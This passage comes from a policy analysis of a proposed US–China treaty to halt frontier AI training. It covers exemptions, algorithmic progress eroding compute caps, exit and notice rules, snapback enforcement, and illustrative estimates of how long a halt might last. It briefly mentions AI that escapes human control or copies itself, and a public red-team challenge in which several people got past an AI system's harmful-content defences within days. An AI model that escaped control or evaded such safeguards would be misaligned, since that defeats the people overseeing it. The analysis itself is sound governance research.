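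The moratorium still greatly reduced whaling. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by campaigners against whaling, counts more than 44,000 whales killed since 1986, while whalers killed roughly 80,000 in 1964 alone. Whale populations can recover from a few hundred deaths a year, but one bad exemption may defeat an AI halt. Suppose a halt allowed four exempt training runs a year, and each had a 1 in 200 chance of producing a system that nobody could control. The chance of at least one such system within twenty-five years would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 percent. If the chance per run were 1 in 1,000, it would be 10 percent.

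An exemption can also go to a country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, its 45 members exempted India from the rule that most customers must open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. India opened 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors but kept the others and its weapons plants closed. China then went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, arguing that an older deal covered them. If the founders of a halt offered India a higher training cap to get it to join, South Korea and others could ask for the same.

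The Montreal Protocol, which phased out profitable chemicals, handled some of its exemptions better. Rich countries agreed to stop using methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored crops, by 2005. Farmers with no workable substitute could apply for a critical-use exemption. A technical committee reviewed the requests, and the members approved a tonnage, usually for one year. The United States received about 9,550 tonnes for 2005, or 37 percent of its 1991 consumption, which was more than the 30 percent cap just before the ban. But its allowance fell to about 235 tonnes for 2016 and then ended. A separate exemption for treating traded goods against pests has no ceiling or expiry date, and worldwide use under it has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year.

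### Who would ask for exemptions from an AI halt

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Coalition Technical Body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general deemed safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council on which neither country has a veto. Ten governments could therefore grant an exemption that both the United States and China opposed, or refuse one that both wanted.

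Neither draft sets an end date for exemptions, so they would continue by default. Under both drafts, emergency changes to the cap, including those that tighten it, would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them.

Safety research has the best case for an exemption, because researchers may need stronger models to learn whether their methods work. It is also the closest parallel to scientific whaling, since a company could describe much of its ordinary development as safety work. An applicant should have to explain in advance what question a training run would answer and why a smaller model could not answer it, and someone other than its own government should judge the explanation. Medical exemptions would have the most public support, because dying patients would be asking for them.

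A military exemption would be the most dangerous, because other members could not see what it covered. The European Union's AI Act, a recent precedent, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no such exemption, but it would let inspectors treat clusters differently according to their sensitivity for national security. A defence ministry could try to stretch that clause into an exemption.

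### When technology overtakes the limit

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles but not shorter-range ones, and it drew no precise line between the two. By the early 1990s the United States was designing defences against short-range missiles that might also stop some long-range ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, Russia wanted limits on these systems because it feared that the United States might use them against Russian missiles. In September 1997 the two sides agreed that the treaty would not cover interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second, provided neither side tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or further than 3,500 kilometres. Each country would still judge for itself whether its faster interceptors complied.

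An exemption for "narrow" AI would raise the same problem. A drug-discovery system might begin by predicting the shapes of molecules, then learn to read research papers, plan experiments and write its own software. Each addition could look reasonable to a reviewer who compared the new version only with the previous one. Reviewers would need to compare each version with what the negotiators meant to exempt.

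Better algorithms would also loosen the compute cap. If they cut the computing needed by a factor g each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows after t years what would have taken 10²⁴ × gᵗ at the start. The table gives the multiple gᵗ:

| Yearly improvement | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (the drafters' estimate without a halt) | 243 | 59,000 | 850 billion |
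| 1.5 times | 8 | 58 | 25,000 |
| 1.2 times | 2.5 | 6 | 95 |
| 1.1 times | 1.6 | 2.6 | 11 |

Progress could not continue at the top row's rate for decades, but the slower rates would also weaken the cap. Even if research restrictions cut progress to 20 percent a year, a training run at the cap would after thirteen years produce a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, the coalition would have to keep lowering the cap. With threefold progress each year, the cap would have to drop below the draft's 10²² FLOP reporting threshold in little more than four years. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that anyone could own outside a monitored facility, can do 10²² FLOP in about a week.

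Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, which is roughly two years' progress at once. A review conference every three years could easily come too late to respond to such a jump. Their draft includes a useful protection, which is that runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so a new technique would be forbidden in those runs until the Technical Body approved it. But each approval would loosen the cap, and companies would constantly push for more.

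### Rules that nobody enforces

American law lets the president ban imports from a country that undermines the whaling moratorium. Presidents have formally found several times that Norway or Iceland was doing so, but none has banned imports from either. A threat over fish that Japan badly wanted worked in the 1980s, but the United States had no such leverage over Norway, a NATO ally.

Governments also avoid using the inspections they have negotiated. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but none has done so in more than twenty-nine years, despite accusations against Syria and Russia. A challenge might find nothing, or prompt one in return. Scher and colleagues modelled their proposed challenge inspections on these, and both Washington and Beijing would have to approve each one. Under a halt,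 the two governments might stop requesting inspections during a trade negotiation and never resume.

### Signs of erosion

Outsiders can follow the growth of scientific whaling because the IWC publishes every country's catch and its legal basis. The AI drafts provide less. Under the Scher draft the Technical Body would share details of declared training runs with the United States and China, and under *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the agency would normally share them with nobody. Publishing only the number, size and purpose of exempt runs would reveal few secrets and would let independent researchers track most of these signs:

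| What to track | Warning sign | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of key terms | A government announces a new reading alone, or cites secret papers | ABM Treaty, 1985 |
| Computing used in exempt runs | It grows every year, or no exemption ever ends | Japan's scientific catch |
| Scores of permitted systems on the tests used when the halt began | Scores rise while the cap stays the same | Missile defences in the 1990s |
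| Inspections and monitoring equipment | Fewer requests, equipment removed | Norway, 2023 |

The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that in 2023 Norway stopped requiring whaling vessels to carry the automatic boxes that recorded their activity. Test scores are the hardest sign to interpret, because companies can train a system to do well on known tests. Monitors would need to keep some tests secret and rerun old tests on every new system.

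### Remedies and where they have failed

An interpretive body lets members settle a disputed term before one of them acts on its own reading. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives this job to a research division that could both explain the limits on research and change them, so the division itself could loosen the halt. Such a body can also be ignored or act too slowly, as the whaling cases show. The IWC passed resolutions in 1987 and 1989 asking Iceland to reconsider its scientific catches, but Iceland went on hunting until 1990. The International Court of Justice's judgment on Japan's whaling was binding, but it came very late, and Japan eventually left the IWC. A body for AI would have to answer within weeks, before a company had spent billions relying on its government's reading.

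Agreed statements can settle foreseeable questions in advance by giving worked examples of what does and does not count as training. But Sofaer built his case on an agreed statement that promised future discussion without saying what the parties could do in the meantime. The 1997 statements on missile defence were much more precise, but they never took effect. Clinton said he would send them to the Senate once Russia's parliament had approved START II. The parliament approved it in April 2000, but Clinton never sent the statements, and the United States left the ABM Treaty two years later.

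Regular revision works best when a failure to agree leaves the stricter rule in place. Changing the whaling rules takes a three-quarters majority, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) explains, so the ban has continued although many members wanted to end it. With a fixed compute cap, if the council cannot agree, the number stays the same and the real limit loosens as research advances. The drafters could instead make the cap fall by a set percentage each year unless the council chose another figure. That percentage would be a guess at the pace of research, and if it were too high, companies would lose permitted work for no gain in safety. A rule that members could not relax also helped drive Japan out of the IWC.

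If exemptions expire, applicants must justify them again each time. This worked for methyl bromide partly because farmers gradually found other ways to kill pests. AI companies would have no such substitute, and Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever its purpose. A yearly ceiling on all exempt computing would at least make applicants compete with each other. The 2005 allowance for American farmers suggests that the founders should set that ceiling before the first applications arrive.

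A Senate condition like the one on the INF Treaty would stop a president from loosening the halt without the Senate's consent. But requiring consent can also hold up repairs, as the missile-defence statements showed. The Senate could avoid this by consenting in advance to any change that tightened the limits and voting only on changes that loosened them.

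## Choosing the agreement's length, exit rules and conditions for ending

Drafters have to decide how long a halt lasts, how a member can leave, and what would lift the limits. If they leave any of these out, general treaty law applies instead.

### What happens if the text is silent

The default rules for leaving a treaty come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Article 54 lets a member leave in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the members consent. Under Article 56, a member may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the members intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and must then give twelve months' notice.

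A halt agreement with no exit clause probably would not imply a right to leave. Helfer (2012) recounts in *Terminating Treaties* that Humphrey Waldock, who drafted an early version of the rule on implied exit for the UN, listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. He thought states could leave alliances and trade agreements. Other drafters disagreed with his lists, so the final text leaves each case open to argument.

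Article 62 allows exit after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the members did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks the most likely trigger would be a country outside the halt gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members have. But if the treaty contained rules for dealing with outsiders, the members could hardly claim they had not foreseen this. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Hungary, which wanted to leave a treaty on building dams on the Danube.

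These defaults have worked better against weak states than strong ones. When North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General refused to accept the withdrawal, and North Korea later resumed reporting under the treaty. But the United States quit a protocol on consular disputes with immediate effect, ignoring the twelve months' notice. It has never ratified the Vienna Convention, although it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

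### Duration and grounds for leaving

A treaty can run indefinitely or for a fixed term, and the seven great-power treaties counted earlier suggest that indefinite ones last longer. Four of them (ABM, INF, CFE and Open Skies) had unlimited duration and stayed legally in force for 28 years on average, compared with 14 years for the other three. The Washington Naval Treaty ended on the first date its text allowed, START I lapsed after fifteen years although the parties could have extended it, and New START lapsed after its only extension.

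Seven cases are weak evidence, and governments may choose short terms for the limits they like least. But the type of term could plausibly explain the difference, because a fixed-term treaty ends unless its members agree to extend it, and rivals on bad terms often fail to agree. An unlimited treaty stays in force until somebody acts to end it.

Most exit clauses require notice but no reason, while arms control treaties usually require both. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member must decide that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must then describe those events to the other members and the Security Council three months before leaving, as ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* explains. The leaver alone judges whether the events qualify, so the clause cannot stop a determined government,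 but it does limit the reasons a government can give. If a halt had a similar clause, a president who wanted to leave because of a tariff dispute would have to find a reason connected with AI.

A treaty could also forbid exit altogether, but Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, knew of none that expressly does. The UN Charter has no exit clause, but Indonesia still left the UN in 1965, returning the next year. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has joined, lets a member leave with a year's notice, but not while it is fighting a war. Washington or Beijing might most want to leave a halt during a war over Taiwan, when such a rule might also restrain them least.

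### How much notice to require

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. About 60 percent had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Finke compared the notice periods in 86 of these agreements and found that a four-month period would fall at the 28th percentile, so most required longer notice. Helfer reports that notice periods of six and twelve months are the most common.

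Koremenos and Nau treat withdrawal terms as an incentive to join. Governments sign treaties without knowing how they will turn out, so the right to leave works like insurance. Helfer adds that it can make governments willing to accept deeper commitments, and gives those that change their minds an alternative to cheating in secret. But members invest less in an agreement if they expect their partners to leave. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) finds, in an economic model, that the possibility of exit makes it best to start with shallower cooperation. A halt could not easily start that way, because a partial halt might not prevent superintelligence.

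A long notice period can also attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that the notice protects those who stay from a partner's sudden exit. This fits a later finding by Koremenos, which Helfer cites, that notice periods tend to be longer in treaties whose members have an incentive to cheat.

Finke nonetheless recommends a halt of only four months. He assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict expansion by a country outside the agreement. In his scenario, such a country, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free to train before the data centre is finished. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale centre takes twelve months, but one company completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose four.

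Finke's argument about notice of withdrawal assumes a cap near the size of today's frontier runs, and it depends on that assumption. Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 800 H100 chips working at half speed could finish a run at the limit in a month, and a country could install that many in weeks. By Finke's reasoning, the notice period would then have to be so short that it would not protect the other members.

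Members could respond better to this threat by changing the limits together. A new rival outside the halt would worry both Washington and Beijing, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues they could amend the agreement as soon as they both agreed. They would need to withdraw individually only if they disagreed about the threat, which is when a longer delay before withdrawal would be most useful.

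The notice period could be longer than a four-year presidential term. A state can cancel its notice at any time before it takes effect, so the next American president would always get a chance to stay in the agreement. But China would be unlikely to wait four years after the United States had announced that it was leaving, and both countries would spend the time preparing to race.

The agreement should close two loopholes, however long its notice period is. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty at once by reviving an old notice, so a country that cancels its notice should have to restart the full period if it later decides to leave. A country can also avoid the notice period by suspending its obligations. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty at the same time as it gave six months' notice, citing Russia's breach. A halt agreement could allow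 suspension only after inspectors had confirmed a violation, provided they had to report within days.

### Two worked proposals

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties of a leaver | Prove that it cannot build dangerous AI | None specified |
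| Who loosens the limits | The United States and China, by consensus | The parties, on conditions that a new body proposes |
| If they cannot agree | The limits stay | The parties extend for two years or let the agreement end |

Article XV of the MIRI draft sets unusually strict conditions for leaving. During the notice period, the departing country must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or use dangerous AI afterwards. It must also disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or send them to places abroad that the Executive Council approves. Scher and colleagues say they could not readily find a precedent for these conditions.

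The rule might work against a small country, but the United States has most of the world's AI computing. A president who had decided to leave would not hand it over, and he could block any council decision against him because Article XV does not take away a departing member's vote. Since leaving lawfully would mean giving up so much, he would probably stop complying instead. In practice, the clause would forbid the two most important members from leaving lawfully but give no one a way to make them stay.

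Finke's plan has the opposite weakness. A new organisation would spend up to five years working out the conditions for raising the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties accepted the conditions, the limits would presumably continue until researchers and governments met them. If the parties could not agree, the halt would end after five years, or seven with the extension. Finke assumes that China and all the NATO countries, 33 governments in total, would sign. He suggests that a smaller group could decide if unanimity seemed unlikely, but any government in that group could still let the halt expire by rejecting every proposal.

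The halt could also weaken before the deadline. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected it to lapse would use its last years to prepare for its end.

### Enforcement clauses and the Iran nuclear deal

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto a finding that it had broken the rules. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran faced a similar problem, because any permanent member of the Security Council could veto new sanctions. They arranged for earlier UN sanctions to return through a process that no member could veto.

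Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and to keep its stockpile under 300 kilograms, both for fifteen years. In return it got relief from most nuclear-related sanctions. Under a rule known as snapback, any participant could report a serious Iranian breach to the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would come back after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back.

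The deal had no equivalent protection against an American breach. It was an unsigned political commitment with no notice period. Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. One of his complaints was that the deal's limits would expire. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them one after another, and in 2021 began enriching uranium to 60 percent.

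The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council said it had lost the right by leaving the nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany succeeded in 2025. They reported Iran to the Council on 28 August, seven weeks before the power was due to expire. Votes to keep the sanctions lifted or delay their return by six months failed, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China called their return invalid. Iran had already accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent by June, when Israel and the United States bombed its main enrichment sites.

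The reversed vote worked as its designers intended, but it could only restore earlier penalties, and only until the power expired. A halt agreement could use the same method without an expiry date. If inspectors reported a breach, agreed penalties would begin after ten days unless both Washington and Beijing voted to stop them. Only the inspectors could start the process, because otherwise either government could punish the other on a false charge.

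Penalties would matter less to the United States or China than the prospect of the other resuming training. Scher and colleagues therefore mention physical versions of the idea but leave them out of their draft. The two governments could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chip clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either would make a quick exit much harder, but would also let a rival threaten to shut down hospitals and businesses that relied on AI. Both governments might refuse for that reason alone.

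### Tests for lifting the limits

Finke calls a test for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and grades the options on four qualities. The most important is accuracy, which is whether the test captures the real danger even when companies try to satisfy it artificially. Sovereignty is second, and is how much freedom the test leaves governments. Verifiability is third, and is whether everyone can tell that someone has met the test. The last is precedent, which is whether something similar has worked before.

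| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent | Rough score out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 23 |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low | 21 |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium | 19 |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High | 19 |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low | 18 |
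| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium | 17 |
| Decide the test later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium | None |

Finke assigned the grades but not the scores, which count low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 and weight the qualities 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. The absence of incidents seems to rank too high in second place. Finke doubts that a period without incidents during the halt would show that development without the halt would be safe, and points out that someone who wanted to keep the halt could cause incidents on purpose. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

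Preparedness means progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI. A council of experts could judge overall preparedness, for example by estimating the chance that unrestricted development would cause human extinction within twenty-five years. Governments might reject its judgment, since they could weigh unemployment or war differently from the experts. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove mathematically that a system will meet a safety requirement, or fully explain its outputs using concepts people understand.

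Narrow tests are easier to check, but it is also easier for an unsafe system to pass them. Finke describes an attempt to stop an AI system from producing harmful content. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours in total attacking the system, and none got past its defences in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Under a treaty that accepted the first result, governments would have raised the cap too early.

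### Does a halt need an agreed ending?

Supporters of an agreed ending argue that governments will not sign without one. A government that expects AI to raise growth substantially wants to know when it can have that growth, and Finke thinks governments will revise their views on AI faster than on most policy issues. If they see no legitimate way out, they are more likely to cheat. With a stated test for ending the halt, safety researchers would also know what to work on. The argument is plausible, but governments have joined treaties of unlimited duration that have no such test, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, although they gave up much less than they would under a halt.

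Opponents reply that nobody yet knows what convincing evidence of safety would look like, so officials in the 2040s will be able to write a better test than negotiators can now. They add that companies with billions at stake would try to satisfy the wording of any test in the treaty rather than its purpose. Some people, including Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, think certain levels of AI should never be built, which would make a test unnecessary.

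The risk of ending the halt too early depends on how often a test wrongly declares AI safe. If a panel reviewed the evidence every year and had a 5 percent chance each time of making this mistake, the halt would have only a 28 percent chance of lasting twenty-five years. Requiring an American and a Chinese panel to agree would cut the yearly risk to 0.25 percent and raise the chance to 94 percent, if their mistakes were independent. They would not be fully independent, because both panels would read the same research and face similar lobbying. Requiring both to agree would also delay approval once AI was safe. If each panel had an even chance each year of recognising that it was safe, the average wait would rise from two years to four.

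Deciding the test later, as Finke proposes, settles part of the dispute. Governments would know at the start who would write the conditions and by when, and researchers would have some years under the halt to learn what the conditions should require. But postponing a hard argument is risky. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) argues that treaties negotiated amid intense disagreement have often held up better than those that nearly everyone supported. If that applies to a halt, negotiators should at least argue openly at the start about which dangers the test must cover.

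### Terms for a halt of twenty-five years

A halt that must last twenty-five years would do better to start from the MIRI draft's unlimited duration and twelve months' notice, and add Finke's organisation for writing the tests. The organisation would propose conditions by the fifth year, and the cap would rise in steps once both governments accepted that researchers had met them. If the governments disagreed, the limits would stay. This consensus rule matters because under the alternative draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the council members present and voting could change the cap, so as few as six governments might be enough to raise it.

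The agreement should replace the demand that a departing state surrender its chips with a rule that the two largest members might obey. It could require a former member to admit inspectors and announce large training runs for several years. Some treaties already bind states after they leave. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for twenty years after a member withdraws (Huikuri 2023). The United States and China might accept such a rule because each would want to know what the other was doing. It would not stop a race, but it might keep ignorance from making one more reckless.

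An unlimited agreement would put off some governments that would sign for five years, and it would give later voters less control over a policy they never chose. The halt could also outlast its purpose. If researchers solved the safety problem in year eight, a government that benefited from the halt could keep denying it. The other government could still leave with a year's notice, which limits this abuse but would probably end the whole agreement.

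If the two governments would accept only five years, the drafters could try to have the limits continue after that unless one government gave notice. A government set on a short halt would see that this could make the halt last longer. But to end it, that government would have to act publicly and give its reasons, instead of letting the agreement expire.

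## Estimating the chance that a halt lasts twenty or thirty years

Six things could end a halt: loss of belief in the danger, economic pressure, cheating, outsiders, a change of government and the gradual weakening of its rules. Adding together a yearly probability for each gives a rough yearly chance that the halt ends, and from that we can estimate its chance of lasting twenty or thirty years. The estimate below is only an illustration, because past treaties support some of its numbers and others are guesses, but it helps show which assumptions matter most.

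### Putting a yearly rate on each cause

A halt on the MIRI model would have no end date, so its closest precedents are the four great-power treaties of unlimited duration (ABM, INF, CFE and Open Skies). All four ended, after effective lives totaling 83 years, which implies that each treaty had a 4.8 percent chance of ending per year. Russian breaches ended the effective lives of INF and Open Skies, a rate of 2.4 percent a year. The United States left the ABM Treaty because of threats from outsiders, a rate of 1.2 percent a year.

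If 15 percent of new presidents from the other party withdrew, as happened with past arms treaties, the American risk would be about 2.2 percent a year. Some of those past withdrawals were responses to cheating or outsiders, so the middle case uses 1.5 percent to avoid counting the same exit twice. The 1.5 percent also has to cover the risk from a succession in China.

No great-power treaty ended because people stopped fearing the weapon or because companies wanted lost profits back, so the yearly chances that fading fear of AI or economic pressure would end a halt are guesses. If the chance from fading fear is 0.7 percent a year, there is about a one-in-six chance that it ends the halt within twenty-five years.

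| Cause | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of belief | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.5% | Guess |
| Economic pressure | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | Guess; the Montreal Protocol has held, Prohibition lasted under fourteen years |
| Cheating | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | INF and Open Skies |
| Outsiders | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% | ABM; new nuclear powers outside the NPT appeared at about 5% a year |
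| Change of government | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.0% | Record of new American presidents |
| Hollowing out | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | Guess; scientific whaling |
| **Total** | **2%** | **6%** | **12%** | |

Compounding each total gives the chance that the halt is still working after a given number of years:

| Case | 10 years | 20 years | 25 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 82% | 67% | 60% | 55% |
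| Middle | 54% | 29% | 21% | 16% |
| Pessimistic | 28% | 8% | 4% | 2% |

Adding the rates slightly overstates the risk that a halt will end, because a halt can end only once. Correcting for this would raise the middle estimate of the chance that a halt lasts twenty-five years by only one percentage point. The middle total is higher than the 4.8 percent rate for past treaties because none of those treaties made governments give up a profitable technology.

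Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. If the optimistic and pessimistic cases each have a one-in-four chance of being right, and the middle case has a one-in-two chance, a halt has a 33 percent chance of lasting twenty years, 27 percent of lasting twenty-five and 22 percent of lasting thirty. These chances are higher than in the middle case alone because the halts that last are mostly the ones that were easy to keep. For the same reason, the longer a halt has lasted, the more likely it is to continue. One that had reached its tenth year would have a 40 percent chance of lasting another twenty.

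### Which assumptions matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one rate at a time from the middle case, in which the halt has a 21 percent chance of lasting twenty-five years.

| Rate changed | Chance of 25 years with the optimistic rate | With the pessimistic rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 28% | 16% |
| Outsiders | 26% | 14% |
| Change of government | 26% | 14% |
| Economic pressure | 25% | 18% |
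| Loss of belief | 24% | 17% |
| Hollowing out | 23% | 19% |

No single improvement makes a long halt likely. Even if inspectors made cheating impossible, the chance of a halt lasting twenty-five years would rise only to 32 percent. Removing both cheating and the risk from changes of government would raise it to 47 percent. To get an even chance, the founders would therefore have to reduce at least three of the six rates.

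### When one cause sets off another

Adding the rates understates the effect of fading belief, because a public that no longer feared superintelligence would also put up less resistance to lobbyists and to presidents who wanted to leave. Suppose belief faded after fifteen years, doubling the total of the other five rates from 5.3 to 10.6 percent a year. The halt would then have a 14 percent chance of lasting twenty-five years and an 8 percent chance of lasting thirty, compared with 26 and 20 percent if belief never faded.

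Hostility between Washington and Beijing could also raise several rates at once, for example during a war scare over Taiwan. Suppose the total rate is 2 percent in calm years and 14 percent in hostile ones, and that one year in three is hostile. A halt with eight hostile years in twenty-five would have the same 21 percent chance of lasting as before. But hostile years tend to come in long spells. If two-thirds of halts had no hostile years and the rest had only hostile years, 41 percent would last. The founders could not control relations over the next twenty-five years, but they would improve the halt's chances by starting it during a thaw.

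A disaster caused by AI could make a halt more likely to last. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June in which the median AI expert saw a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. They were not assuming a halt, which might prevent some of these events.

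Suppose a disaster during the halt cut the total rate from 6 to 3 percent. If the effect wore off after nine years, as it did for flood insurance, the chance of the halt lasting twenty-five years would rise from 21 to 28 percent. If the lower rate applied for all twenty-five years, the chance would be 47 percent. A disaster could also make the halt less likely to last, especially if each government blamed the other's systems for it.

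### Would it last long enough?

In the middle case, a five-year halt has a 73 percent chance of lasting all five years. But an agreement may have to last longer than the halt. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. The agreement would have to hold for eleven years, and the chance of that is about 50 percent.

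The plan to wait for more capable researchers requires a halt of at least twenty-one to twenty-seven years before they start work. The halt has a 27 percent chance of reaching its twenty-first year and a 19 percent chance of reaching its twenty-seventh.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, considers copying human brains into software as a possible shortcut. The copies could then run faster and in large numbers. He thinks the technology is still far off, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a large effort could speed it up. AI could also help if the halt permitted that use.

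### What a halt that fails in year twelve has bought

In the middle case, half of all halts would end within about eleven years, so a failure in year twelve would be typical. The benefit of a halt that long depends mainly on how fast safety research goes.

In Gan's scenario, full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and each year of safety research cuts the danger of every later system by almost two-thirds. A one-year pause would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. By the same arithmetic, a second year would bring it below 20 percent and a third below 10. If research went ten times more slowly, the chance would be about 33 percent after twelve years and 10 percent after twenty-five, ignoring accidents during the halt. A halt that failed after twelve years would therefore still have removed more than half of the danger. These are scenario figures,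 and they depend on the assumption that research on permitted systems will still apply to much stronger ones.

Carlsmith offers a test for when to end a halt. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, at 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than a threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to people who care mostly about future generations. Carlsmith thinks a halt could easily pass this test for years, but perhaps not for decades. At Gan's fast rate of research, the sixth year would already reduce the risk by less than one point.

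The danger after a failed halt is a rebound, because countries could apply all the chips and ideas they had stored up at once. If research capacity has grown R times during the halt, the 18-month step to AI that surpasses human scientists in Gan's model shrinks to

(12/ln 2) × ln(1 + 1.83/R) months

Research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, and better algorithms can count as extra computing power. The table shows the effect after a twelve-year halt if growth in computing power then returned to its old pace.

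| Growth during the halt | Effective computing, compared with the start | Time for the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18 months |
| Algorithms improve 20% a year | 9 times | 8 months |
| Chips grow 25% a year | 15 times | 7 months |
| Both | 130 times | Under 3 months |

Researchers would have far less time to test each new system before the next one arrived, and governments would have less time to respond. Several countries might also make the jump at the same time, each afraid of falling behind. A halt that limited the number of chips would reduce this danger. A halt that let chips accumulate and also restricted safety research could leave the world worse off than no halt.

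Governments might not be able to restart a halt that had lapsed either. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from MIRI's technical governance team, analyses developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to.

### One long halt or several short ones

Governments might find it easier to sign a five-year halt and renew it than to sign one long halt. Suppose short terms cut the yearly chance of collapse from 6 to 4 percent, because a government that expects an early end has less reason to withdraw. Reaching year twenty-five would take four renewals, and each would need about an 88 percent chance of success for the series to match the single halt's 21 percent chance of lasting that long. That would be hard to achieve, since New START is the only fixed-term great-power treaty that the parties ever extended. If each renewal had a 70 percent chance,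 the series would have a 9 percent chance of lasting twenty-five years.

The comparison is closer if every year of restraint counts, even when the halt ends early. Over a planned twenty-five years, the single halt would last 12.3 years on average, and the renewable series 9.7. The short halts would therefore produce more years of restraint on average if governments were at least 27 percent more likely to sign them, which seems plausible. But a series that usually ended within ten years would do little for the plan to wait for a new generation of researchers.

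Carlsmith instead proposes limits that continue at every level of AI, with developers allowed to move up a level once they have met its safety standard. He thinks it is misleading to picture one pause after which the race resumes as before. Under his approach, the stored-up progress would not all be released on a single date.

The drawback is that somebody has to judge each safety case. An American laboratory would have to show its methods to an international body that employed Chinese staff, and the US government would assume they had leaked. Any secret programme could use the leaked methods to catch up. Carlsmith thinks governments could share the methods openly or find a cleverer way to check the evidence, but expects the country in the lead to resist sharing.

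A permanent ban on a few capabilities could outlast a broader halt. Finke suggests, for example, banning AI that can copy itself without human help, and argues that a limit that directly targeted the danger would not need a test for when to lift it.

### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts cover whether governments will reach an agreement. None of those below asks how long it would last.

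| Forecast | Probability | When made |
|---|---|---|
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 (Metaculus) | 9% | June 2026 |
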